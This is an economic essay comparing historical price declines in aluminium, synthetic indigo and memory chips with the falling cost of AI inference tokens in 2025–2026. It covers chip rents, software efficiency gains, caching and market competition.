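Few new sellers entered the market after the patents ended. In 1912 Alcoa settled a government case by promising not to join with others in controlling the price, according to EBSCO's *Alcoa Is Convicted of Violating the Sherman Antitrust Act*. The government sued again in 1937, alleging that Alcoa had made four successive agreements with foreign producers, who promised to stay out of the American market or to sell there only under restrictions, according to the case brief *United States v. Aluminum Co. Of America*. Court findings published by the US Justice Department show that foreign producers also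 limited their own output through quotas in the early 1930s.

Aluminium sellers had enough control to keep the American price nearly steady through the Great Depression. Demand fell in every part of the economy, yet the price slipped only from $0.243 a pound in 1929 to $0.233 in 1933. Consumer prices fell by about a quarter, so aluminium became more expensive compared with other goods. By contrast, solar manufacturers, with many rivals and idle plants, could not hold their prices for even a year.

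Electricity sets a more lasting price floor, because making each pound of aluminium takes a lot of it. When the US government lifted price controls in 1974, after the oil shock, the price rose from $0.26 to $0.43, which the USGS attributes to the cost of energy. In 2000 and 2001, expensive power led many smelters in the Pacific Northwest to cut production, and several never reopened. Companies built new smelters where power was cheaper. Iceland's smelting capacity grew almost eightfold between 1995 and 2009, and capacity in the Middle East nearly tripled. The world price floor therefore depends on the cost of power at the smelters that buyers still need, and it falls when production moves to places with cheaper power.

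Prices have also risen far above that floor when capacity was short. After a glut in the early 1980s, producers permanently closed their excess plants. Demand then recovered, and the price rose from $0.47 in 1982 to $1.10 in 1988. It had halved by 1993, after large amounts of Russian metal entered the market during a recession.

### Synthetic indigo

Until the end of the nineteenth century, the blue dye indigo came from plants, and British India supplied four fifths of it. Kumar (2007), in *Plantation science*, cites an estimate that the world's plant indigo was worth 80 million marks a year, as much as the combined sales of Europe's coal-tar dye factories. The German chemist Adolf Baeyer had made indigo artificially by 1878, but an early commercial version cost twice as much as the plant dye and failed. Two German companies, BASF and Hoechst, bought the rights to a cheaper method in 1890.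 BASF launched its product in July 1897, and Hoechst soon followed. According to BASF's *Who we are*, the company had spent 17 years and 18 million gold marks, more than its share capital, on development.

According to Lepsius (1914), *Deutschlands chemische Industrie*, pure indigo cost over 16 marks a kilogram in 1897 and less than 7 in 1914, a fall of about 5% a year (an annual log rate of about 0.05). The wholesale price of lab-grown diamonds, which also copy a natural good, fell about 34% a year. Costs may have fallen faster for diamonds, but the number of sellers probably explains much of the difference. Dozens of companies could buy diamond reactors, while only two held the rights to the indigo process, and they had large research costs to recover.

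Even this slow decline ruined the Indian planters. Lepsius's trade figures, converted here to tonnes, show how quickly the planters lost their market.

| Year | Indian indigo exports | Average value per tonne | German indigo exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1896 | 9,517 tonnes | £375 | 581 tonnes |
| 1899 | 6,868 tonnes | £288 | 1,364 tonnes |
| 1902 | 4,559 tonnes | £271 | 5,284 tonnes |
| 1905 | 2,502 tonnes | £222 | 11,165 tonnes |
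| 1908 | 1,651 tonnes | £257 | 15,456 tonnes |
| 1911 | 861 tonnes | £261 | 21,618 tonnes |

The German exports of 1896 were plant indigo, because the synthetic dye was not yet on sale. Later German exports were mostly a paste containing 20% indigo, while the Indian cakes contained about 60%. The German tonnage therefore overstates the amount of dye. India's indigo fields shrank from 1.5 million acres in 1896 to 300,000 in 1914.

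The planters had cut their price by 41% by 1905, but they struggled to cut costs. Their workers were already close to revolt over pay, so the planters could not cut wages, and the chemists they hired found no large savings. A higher-yielding plant from Java gave 50% more dye, but it came too late. Kumar's *Plantation Indigo and Synthetic Indigo* reports that in January 1907 a London broker quoted synthetic paste at 9 pence a pound and Indian indigo of 63% strength at 36 pence, or 45 pence for a pound of pure synthetic indigo and 57 pence for the plant dye. The planters argued that the other substances in their dye improved the colour, and a trial at an Indian textile mill supported them, but few buyers would pay extra.

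By 1904 two groups of German dye companies had fixed prices, set quotas and shared profits, according to the company history *BASF Aktiengesellschaft*, which also mentions a marketing agreement for indigo. *German Industry and Global Enterprise*, by Abelshauser, von Hippel and colleagues, dates to 1905 the alliance of BASF, Bayer and Agfa, which competed with a similar one between Hoechst, Cassella and Kalle. BASF and Hoechst were in rival groups, so an indigo agreement could have limited competition only if it included companies from both.

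The trade figures are weak evidence that such an agreement worked for a while. The average value of German indigo exports fell from 3.49 marks a kilogram in 1902 to 2.30 in 1905, rose to 2.50 in 1908 and then dropped to 1.93 in 1911. A change in the strength of the paste could explain the rise, but the value of Indian indigo also rose over those three years.

Lepsius's figures were still falling when the First World War cut German companies off from many of their customers. In 1913 those companies made almost 90% of the world's dyes and exported most of them, according to *The Bayer Story* (Verg, Plumpe and Schultheis, 1988). Bayer's net profit that year was 16.8 million marks, a return of about 23% on its shareholders' equity. Bayer also sold medicines, so not all of this profit came from dyes, but it did far better than the loss-making solar companies.

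### Memory chips from many makers to three

Dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, holds the data a computer is working on. The retail price of a megabyte fell from roughly $6,000 in 1980 to about half a cent in 2015, a decline of about a third a year (a log rate of about 0.40). Engineers fitted more memory onto each chip, and rival makers passed the savings on because their chips were nearly interchangeable.

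The decline came with repeated booms and slumps. A memory plant costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, so companies tended to start building together when prices were high and finish after demand had cooled. Prices then fell towards cash cost, and weaker companies left the market. Intel gave up DRAM in 1985. The German maker Qimonda became insolvent in 2009, and Japan's Elpida filed for bankruptcy in 2012 before Micron, an American rival, bought it. Some companies tried to escape the cycle by fixing DRAM prices. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty in the United States to doing so between 1999 and 2002.

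Three companies now make almost all of the world's advanced memory: Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and Micron. With so few makers, each has a reason to hold back output even without an agreement. Suppose that adding 1% to the industry's output lowers the price by 3%. If a company with 3% of the market adds that much, it sells a third more chips at a 3% lower price, so its revenue rises by 29%. If a company with a third of the market does the same, it sells only 3% more chips, so its revenue barely changes.

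This restraint has limits. In 2023, after demand for computers and phones dropped, the same three companies had more capacity than buyers wanted. Prices fell even though there were few sellers, and all three lost money on memory.

### The price rises of 2025 and 2026

AI has since turned that surplus into a shortage. AI chips need stacks of fast DRAM called high-bandwidth memory, and data centres need ordinary DRAM for their servers. The makers shifted production towards these customers, leaving less for laptops and phones. Rojas (2026), in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*, reports that the price set its nineteenth monthly record in a row and was more than double its autumn 2025 level. The price of this unchanged chip therefore rose at an annual log rate of at least 0.7.

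Forecasters repeatedly underestimated the rise. In October 2025 the research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM (the prices large buyers negotiate) to rise 18–23% in the fourth quarter (*Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*, 2025). A month later it expected a rise of 45–50%, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). It also raised its forecast for the first quarter of 2026 from 55–60% to 90–95% (*1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs*, 2026).

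Higher prices brought very little extra supply. According to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4%. The average price therefore rose about 4.5-fold in a year, a log rate of 1.5. Part of this rise may reflect a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory. Even so, the average price of memory, which is one of the costs of AI chips, rose almost as fast as the cost of reaching a fixed score on some AI benchmarks fell.

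Prices are still rising, but more slowly. TrendForce expects conventional DRAM contract prices to rise 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026 (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026). All three makers are adding capacity, and new plants are starting up (TrendForce, *DRAM Market Bulletin*, 2026). But industry sources cited in Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters.

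Both could be true if the shrinkage affects buyers without long contracts. AI and cloud companies have signed three- to five-year agreements covering up to 70% of the makers' capacity, according to *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026). Smaller buyers have to compete for the rest. Past booms ended when new plants opened, and this one may too, but the contracts could delay the effect on prices.

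### Why entry matters

The three goods lost price at very different speeds, even at different times in the same industry.

| Good and period | Starting price | Final price | Annual log rate of fall | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium, per pound, 1850–1887 | $17.00 | $8.00 | 0.02 | No large-scale process |
| Aluminium, 1887–1898 | $8.00 | $0.31 | 0.30 | New process under patent |
| Aluminium, 1898–1906 | $0.31 | $0.36 | −0.02 | Patents still in force |
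| Aluminium, 1906–1911 | $0.36 | $0.20 | 0.12 | Patents expired |
| Pure indigo, per kilogram, 1897–1914 | over 16 marks | under 7 marks | 0.05 | Two leading makers, later agreements |
| DRAM, per megabyte, 1980–2015 | about $6,000 | about $0.005 | 0.40 | Many makers, then few |
| Basic laptop memory chip, autumn 2025 to October 2026 | under $13.75 | $27.50 | −0.7 or faster | Three makers, short capacity |

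Prices fall quickly and by the full drop in cost only where new producers can enter the market freely. They can rise again once sellers are few and capacity is short. Aluminium before 1898 is the main exception on speed. Its price fell quickly under a sole seller, which gained from charging much less while it was building a market. Once it had that market, the price stopped falling for eight years.

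Shortages also raise prices in industries open to newcomers, as happened with polysilicon in the 2000s, but new plants eventually end those shortages. Few companies can start making advanced memory chips, so the three existing makers largely decide how soon the memory shortage ends.

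## Why inference became cheaper: chips, software and margins

Tokens became cheaper in 2026 even though memory, one of the costs of AI chips, became much more expensive. A seller can charge less for a token if it pays less for chip time, gets more tokens out of each hour of it, or keeps a smaller margin. Since 2024, tokens have become cheaper mainly because sellers have gotten more tokens out of each hour and kept smaller margins. Falling chip-time costs also helped at first, but those costs rose in 2026.

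### The cost of a token

A company that serves a model pays for its chips by the hour, whether or not customers are using them. The cost of a million tokens is

cost per million tokens = H × 1,000,000 / (S × 3,600 × U)

Here H is the hourly cost of a chip, including electricity and data-centre space. S is the number of tokens the chip produces per second while it is working, and U is the share of time it is in use. A chip that costs $3 an hour, produces 2,000 tokens a second and works half the time makes 3.6 million tokens an hour (2,000 × 3,600 × 0.5), so a million tokens cost about $0.83.

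| Change | Hourly cost | Tokens per second | Share of time in use | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $3 | 2,000 | 50% | $0.83 |
| Cheaper chip time | $2 | 2,000 | 50% | $0.56 |
| Faster software | $3 | 4,000 | 50% | $0.42 |
| Busier chip | $3 | 2,000 | 75% | $0.56 |
| All three | $2 | 4,000 | 75% | $0.19 |

The gains multiply, as they did in solar modules, so three moderate ones together cut the cost by 78%. The share of time a chip is in use also matters, as it did in the lamp factory, because an idle chip costs nearly as much as a busy one. That is probably one reason Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait, since such work can fill the quiet hours.

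The formula leaves out training and staff costs. It also covers only the cost per token, so it does not include the savings from a model that finishes a task in fewer tokens.

### Newer chips

A new generation of chips usually costs more per hour but produces many more tokens. If a new chip costs $6 an hour and produces 6,000 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $0.56 instead of $0.83, a third less. Gundlach and colleagues use a 30% annual fall in the cost of a fixed amount of computing, so this is roughly one year of progress.

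According to Phillips (2026) in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, however, the cost of renting GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, rose in 2026 while token prices fell. Higher rental prices cannot have made tokens cheaper, so the drop must have come from the other terms of the formula or from the margin.

Phillips concludes that AI companies' costs exceed what they can charge and that the gap is growing. The two price series don't establish this, because they leave out how many tokens each chip produces. Suppose the $3 chip now rents for $4 and the price of a token has halved. The seller keeps the same percentage margin if the chip produces 2.7 times as many tokens. Software improvements can produce a gain that large, but companies rarely publish how many tokens their chips produce.

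### More tokens from the same chip

To generate one token, a chip reads the model's parameters from memory and uses them in many multiplications. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues explain in an earlier version of their study, posted on the forum LessWrong, that the arithmetic and the memory traffic both grow in proportion to the number of parameters used per token. Engineers can therefore make inference cheaper by spreading each reading of the parameters over more tokens, reading them faster, or using fewer of them.

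Batching lets many users share each reading of the model's parameters. Suppose a chip takes 10 milliseconds to read the parameters and 0.1 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for each user. With one user, it produces about 100 tokens a second. With 100 users, it reads the parameters once, does 10 milliseconds of arithmetic and produces 100 tokens in 20 milliseconds, or 5,000 a second. The cost per token falls by 98%, but each user receives 50 tokens a second instead of 100.

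Sellers therefore have to trade low cost against speed. In July 2026 OpenAI introduced a fast mode that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship, up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). OpenAI does not explain how the mode works, but smaller batches would make the model faster and more expensive to run.

**Lower-precision arithmetic**, or quantisation, stores each parameter in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the chip has a quarter as much data to read. Rounding the parameters can make the model slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues count quantisation among the causes of cheaper inference but do not measure its effect separately.

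**Speculative decoding** uses a small, fast model to guess the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. If the small model guesses four tokens and the large model accepts the first three, the pass yields those three and the large model's own choice for the fourth. Without the guesses, the large model would have needed four passes. Better guessing raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%, according to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026).

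OpenAI also rewrote its kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chip. Poorly arranged kernels leave a chip idle while it waits for data. This and other kernel improvements cut the total cost of serving by 20%. If this gain and the one from speculative decoding are independent, together they reduce the cost of output by about 30% on the same hardware.

Load balancing keeps chips in use more of the time by sending each request to a chip with spare capacity. OpenAI describes the savings as dramatic but gives no figure. The company also adjusts batch sizes and other settings for each kind of work, because a long document with a short answer needs different settings from a short question with a long answer.

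### Less work for each answer

**Mixture-of-experts models** use only some of their parameters for each token. The developer divides part of the model into blocks, called experts, and a small routing component chooses a few of them for each token. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses 30 billion per token needs about as much arithmetic as an ordinary model with 30 billion. The chips still have to hold all 600 billion in memory, so the design suits companies that can spread the cost of many chips over many users.

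Gundlach and colleagues compared open-weight mixture-of-experts models with ordinary open-weight models, using scores on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam. Ordinary models gave the cheapest results at low scores but stopped improving at about 60% correct. Mixture-of-experts models supplied most of the best-value choices above that. The researchers do not treat the difference as causal, because the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may have had better training data.

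**Distillation** trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Once a frontier model can write good step-by-step solutions, a developer can train a smaller model to imitate them, which costs less per token to run. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks. The measured fall in the cost of reaching a benchmark score may therefore overstate the fall in the cost of real work.

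OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Luna, its small, cheap model, show how much a better small model can reduce the cost of inference, although the company doesn't say whether it distilled Luna. Luna performs about as well as the frontier models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task. OpenAI published that figure while cutting Luna's price by 80%, so at the old price it would have been about 30%. On this reading, the better model cut the cost per task by a factor of about three, and the price cut reduced it by a further factor of five.

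**Shorter reasoning** reduces the number of tokens in an answer. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models at a score of about 27% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. In April 2025 o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach that score, and in December 2025 GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost about three times as much, so an index of token prices would have recorded an increase, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

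**Reusing cached input** avoids processing the same tokens again. This matters most for agents, which call a model many times to finish one task and send the whole history each time. If an agent takes 30 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, it sends 930,000 input tokens, of which only 60,000 are new.

The saving depends on how the software around the model writes each request, because a chip can reuse earlier work only if a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. A program that inserts the current time at the top of each request loses the whole saving. OpenAI's coding agent adds new messages only at the end, lists its tools in a fixed order and normally limits each tool's output to 10,000 tokens.

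### Algorithms, chips and competition

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effects of better engineering, cheaper chips and shrinking margins on the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score between April 2024 and November 2025.

One estimate uses open-weight models, because competition among hosts should push their prices close to the cost of the chip time. If so, any fall in the cost of reaching a given score with these models comes from better technology. That cost fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. Dividing by the gain from chips, 1.43-fold a year, leaves about 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold a year from other technical improvements.

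The researchers call this remainder algorithmic progress, and the term covers everything technical other than chips, including better training data and distillation. They attribute the gap between open-weight and closed models to competition. Their published figures for the whole market give this split:

| Part of the annual fall in cost | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2-fold (70%) | 3.3-fold (48%) |
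| Cheaper chips | 1.4-fold (21%) | 1.4-fold (15%) |
| Competition (the rest) | 1.2-fold (9%) | 2.5-fold (37%) |
| Total, all models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The percentages are shares of the fall in logs. The totals include both open-weight and closed models, so the table probably understates how much margin the closed models lost.

The estimates are imprecise. The 90% interval for algorithms runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4-fold to 7.9-fold on mathematics. These results cover only the best-value models. When every open-weight model is included, the algorithmic gain falls to 1.9-fold a year on mathematics and 0.85-fold on GPQA Diamond, and a figure below 1 would mean that technology got worse. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming at other goals, such as speed, so the average release is a poor guide to how cheaply the best one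 can work.

The chip figure may be slightly wrong. The researchers assume that cost falls 30% a year, a 1.43-fold improvement, but the Epoch AI note they cite is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*. A 30% gain in performance per dollar is a 1.3-fold improvement, which lowers cost by 23%. Using 1.3 instead of 1.43, algorithms would account for about 3.5-fold or 3.6-fold a year.

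They check their threefold annual gain against an outside laboratory study, which found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025 with hardware held constant. That is only about 1.8-fold a year, so the study supports their figure less than it seems to.

The largest risk is the assumption that the price of an open-weight model equals its cost. A constant margin or loss would not affect the rate at which price falls, but the margin may well have changed. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 in a year, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). If hosts were entering as quickly during the study period, they probably reduced margins on open-weight models, and the study would count that reduction as algorithmic progress.

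PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest token prices don't cover the cost of serving and that private lenders fund the difference. If such subsidies grew between 2024 and 2025, they also inflated the estimate of algorithmic progress. PitchBook's report is about 2026 and written for investors, so it is only a reason to treat that estimate with caution.

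Open-weight prices also go up and down in ways that a host's costs are unlikely to. *OpenRouter price changes* (overfeed.news, 2026) recorded 732 changes in 90 days, 97% of them on open-weight models. The median change was 21%, and four in ten returned a model to an earlier price. These swings are small compared with a threefold annual trend, though, and they should largely average out over many models.

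A reader of the LessWrong version also pointed out that hosts set prices for customers who want fast answers, so even the lowest price may be well above the minimum cost. The researchers agreed, and hoped that using the cheapest host for each model would reduce the effect. A cheap host may also run the model at lower precision, in which case the price is for a slightly worse product.

Open-weight prices also leave out the cost of training. A developer can spend more on training to get a smaller, cheaper-to-run model of the same quality. The host of an open-weight model doesn't pay for that training, so its prices reflect the lower inference cost but not the higher training cost.

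The evidence for the best models supports the claim that design changes lowered costs more than new chips did, because even a 1.8-fold yearly reduction from design is larger than the 1.4-fold reduction from chips. It is much less certain how much of the price decline came from design and how much from competition. That split depends on the gap between two estimates whose intervals overlap heavily, and on GPQA Diamond the gap is too small to distinguish from zero.

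### Why customers paid less in 2026

The average price paid per token on OpenRouter fell 84% between early January and late November 2026. It fell 48% between late February and October in an index that the spending-management company Ramp builds from American businesses' payments to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026).

OpenRouter's figure is much larger than the 17% annual price decline that Zhang and colleagues found for the same marketplace since early 2024. An average of list prices leaves out the discount on reused text, which may explain much of the gap. Prices also fell faster in 2026.

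Agents paid less per token partly because more of their tokens were cached. Cached tokens rose from about 60% of the tokens that agents used on OpenRouter in January to just under 90% in September, according to the company's *Cache is Crucial* (2026). Over the year, an uncached input token cost nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token 28 times as much. If output was 1% of agents' tokens throughout, this shift alone would have halved their average price, even if no seller had changed its prices. The average price fell from $1.00 per million tokens in early January to $0.12 in early November, so caching would explain about a third of the fall in logs.

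Customers also switched to cheaper models. Open-weight models handled 31% of OpenRouter's tokens at the start of December 2025 and 73% in the week of 9 November 2026, but closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending, so a closed-model token cost about eight times as much as an open-weight one. At that ratio, the switch alone would also have halved the average price. This effect overlaps with that of caching, because open-weight tokens are cheap partly because agents use them with heavily cached text. Adding the two would therefore overstate their combined effect.

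Switching to cheaper open-weight models does not always lower the average price per token. Vercel, a cloud company, runs a gateway that passes requests from applications to AI models. Open-weight models grew from 11% of its tokens in April to 29% in June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Yet the average price rose almost 20% in May and stayed flat in June, so other customers must have moved to more expensive models or used them in more expensive ways. The average fell 13.6% in July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

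Analysts disagree about whether open-weight models drove the fall in prices because they study different customers. Steve Hou of Silicon Data, whose token price index fell 54% between late May and October, attributes the fall partly to customers who moved from frontier models to open ones. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) finds that open-weight models did not drive the fall among Ramp's customers, because at most 3.6% of them use such models. Ramp's index covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could not show a switch to open-weight models.

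Ramp's customers shifted some of their use of OpenAI and Anthropic to those companies' cheaper models. Frontier models' share of tokens dropped from 53% in August to 45% in early September, and some businesses made cheaper models the default for their staff. This shift probably explains little of the fall in price. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that frontier models took 67.7% of spending in September, so each of their tokens cost roughly 2.6 times as much as a token from a standard model. At that ratio, the drop in share lowers the average price by only about 7%. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that between 1 August and early September, the effective price fell 38% at OpenAI and 22% at Anthropic. Price cuts and caching must explain most of those falls.

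The price cuts were unusually large. The table shows list prices per million tokens for OpenAI's Sol models, taken from the timeline in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). The last column applies these prices to an agent whose tokens are 90% cached input, 9% new input and 1% output.

| Model | Date | Input | Output | Cached input | Average for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
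| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | $5 | $30 | $0.50 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, discounted | August 2026 | $4 | $20 | $0.40 | $0.92 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September 2026 | $2 | $10 | $0.20 | $0.46 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | $2 | $10 | $0.10 | $0.37 |

The agent's average price fell 69% in about three months. Cutting only the price of cached input lowers the total bill by a smaller percentage than the cut itself. Anthropic reduced that price by 75% between Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, which saves the agent in the table 29%. Woolf estimates that the cut made the model 70% to 75% cheaper to use, but that would be true only if cached input made up nearly the whole bill.

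Sellers attribute the cuts to lower costs. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5.5 "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5", and OpenAI credited years of efficiency gains for its price cuts on Luna and on Terra, its mid-range model. But Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Roytburg that the companies were being forced to cut prices.

For Luna, Kharazian's explanation fits better. OpenAI cut the price by 80% within weeks of the launch, but the two gains it has measured would lower costs by only about 30%. Savings that OpenAI has not quantified, such as those from load balancing, could account for some of the rest, but a fivefold fall in cost in so short a time is unlikely. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for the cut, because without it Luna would have lost to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. Most of the reduction therefore probably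 came out of OpenAI's margin. Anthropic's explanation is easier to accept for Opus 5.5, which is a new model with a more modest price cut.

### Better designs without new factories

At least up to November 2025, lower production costs explain more of the fall in price for AI inference than for lab-grown diamonds or for solar modules during a price war.

| Good | Price compared | Period | Share of the fall from lower costs (in logs) |
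|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | Module price per watt | 2023–2024 | A quarter to a third |
| Lab-grown diamonds | Wholesale price per carat | 2018–2026 | Two fifths to a half |
| AI inference | Cost of a fixed benchmark score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 63% to 91% |

The solar and diamond shares are based on an assumed learning rate, and the AI share is based on the assumption that open-weight prices track costs, so the shares can be compared only roughly. The solar row also covers an exceptional period. Over the longer period from 1980 to 2012, lower costs explain nearly all of the fall in solar prices.

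Research caused most of the price decline in both solar and AI, but solar companies needed new machines to apply it. Thinner wafers required better saws, and larger plants took years to build. Diamond growers likewise had to buy more reactors.

Once engineers have tested a better kernel or guessing model, a company can install it on the chips it already has, without building a new factory. OpenAI lowered its prices one day after describing its improvements. Being able to deploy software this quickly helps explain why AI prices can fall within weeks by as much as module prices fell over several years.

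Software improvements also add capacity. If they cut the cost of serving by 20%, the same chips can produce 25% more tokens, whereas a solar manufacturer with full production lines would have had to build more lines to increase output. While chips are scarce, the extra capacity lets companies serve more customers. If demand slowed, the same improvements could leave the industry with too much capacity even if nobody built another data centre.

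AI companies still need factories to make the chips, and a new model still has to go through expensive training. The engineering may get cheaper too. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, under human direction, rewrote kernels by itself and ran hundreds of experiments on its own guessing model. Companies are thus starting to use inference for some of the engineering that lowers its price.

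## How low the price of a token can go

Every token takes some time on a chip, however good the software becomes, so the price of chip time sets a minimum price for tokens. In December 2026, an hour on a B200, one of Nvidia's main AI chips, used about $0.17 of electricity, cost the chip's owner perhaps $3 in all, and rented for about $9. Which of these figures sets the minimum depends on how scarce chips are.

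### Electricity, full cost and rent

In *The Great GPU Shortage*, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys the chip rental market, equates a 50-megawatt cluster with about 24,000 recent Nvidia chips. That is 2.1 kilowatts for each chip and the equipment around it, or $0.17 of electricity an hour at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. Staff and repairs add to this cash cost. A company that already owns its chips and has no better use for them gains by selling tokens at any price above its cash cost. Solar prices got stuck near cash cost for the same reason.

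The full cost includes the chip and the building. At current rents, a cloud company earns back the price of a B200 in about nine months, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). If customers rent the chip around the clock at $8.92 an hour, that implies a price of about $59,000. Spread over five years with a 10% return, this is roughly $1.80 an hour. *The AI Bullwhip*, by the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), puts the cost of building a data centre at $20 billion per gigawatt, or $42,000 for each chip's 2.1 kilowatts. Over fifteen years at the same return, that adds about $0.60 an hour. With electricity the total is about $2.60, and staff, repairs and idle hours could bring it to between $3 and $4. Prices can stay below this level for years while existing chips keep running, but investors who expected that would stop building.

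While chips are scarce, chip rents set the effective floor on token prices. An owner who could rent out a B200 for $8.92 an hour gives up income by using it to make tokens that bring in less. An AI company could also use the hour to train its next model. Companies that rent their chips have to cover the rent, because they pay it in cash.

*The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by Ornn, a company that publishes chip price indexes, makes it possible to convert these figures into prices per token. It calculates the cost of running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on chips rented at 1 September 2026 prices. On a B200, a million output tokens cost $0.15 if the chip ran continuously and $0.47 under conditions closer to a live service. The B200 rented for about $6.38 an hour at the time, so it must have produced about 42 million tokens an hour in the first case and 13.6 million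 in the second.

| What the price has to cover | Per chip-hour | Per million output tokens, chip at full use | Per million output tokens, live service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.17 | $0.004 | $0.012 |
| Full cost, without staff, repairs and idle time | $2.60 | $0.06 | $0.19 |
| Market rent, December 2026 | $8.92 | $0.21 | $0.66 |

Larger models cost more per token, but the rent on the chips is still more than 50 times the electricity bill and over three times the full cost. OpenAI does not publish the size of GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest model, which sells for $0.50 per million output tokens. If Luna is about as large as gpt-oss-120b, its price is already close to the rent on the chips but well above the full cost.

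Electricity matters more to suppliers with less efficient machines. Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference* reports that owners of Macs on one rental network were earning $1.23 a day in the autumn of 2026, after steep falls in token prices. A Mac that draws 150 watts all day uses about $0.60 of electricity at a typical American household rate, so its owner would lose money by running it if earnings fell by slightly more than half.

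### Chip rents in 2026

Chip rents fell for years before they rose. One-year contracts for Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, cost about $3 an hour in the first half of that year and $1.70 in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The contract price then rose almost 40% to $2.35 by March 2026, although most observers had expected it to fall further as newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, became available.

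The shortage was worse than that price suggests. SemiAnalysis's broader H100 index, which combines prices from many cloud companies, stayed at about $2.80 from October to March, even though on-demand chips had sold out by February. Cloud companies rarely change their on-demand prices, so in a shortage the chips sell out before the prices rise.

Blackwell rents rose much faster. Tunguz reports in another article that Ornn's price for the B200 went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), an article in a Ukrainian technology outlet based on one from TechCrunch, gives a price of $8.92 for early December, which is nearly four times the early March price.

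| Price | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 rent, one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70, October 2025 | $2.35, March 2026 | +38% |
| B200 rent (Ornn) | $2.31, early March 2026 | $8.92, early December 2026 | +286% |
| B200 rent (SemiAnalysis) | $5.52, early September 2026 | $6.62, early December 2026 | +20% |
| Anthropic tokens, average per million (Ornn) | $1.46, late August 2026 | $0.75, late November 2026 | −49% |

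The indexes move in the same direction but differ in level. Over the last three months in the table, Ornn's B200 price rose 40%, twice as much as SemiAnalysis's. SemiAnalysis gives more weight to the largest cloud companies, whose prices probably move less than those in Ornn's index of completed deals. The page for Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* listed the B200's rent at $6.94 on 21 November.

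By one measure, token prices rose for part of the year. 叶's *Token烧不动了？* reports that Silicon Data's index, which weights each model's price by its use, more than doubled between December 2025 and May 2026. This was probably because customers were moving to more expensive models. The index then fell by more than half by October, and in one week of November it dropped from $0.79 to $0.65 per million tokens. By this index, rents and token prices moved in opposite directions only from about June.

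### How rents can rise while tokens get cheaper

Better software can make tokens cheaper and chips more expensive to rent if it raises a chip's output by a larger factor than the token price falls. If output triples and the token price halves, for example, the chip earns 50% more per hour. While chips are scarce, competition for them pushes rents up towards what the chips earn.

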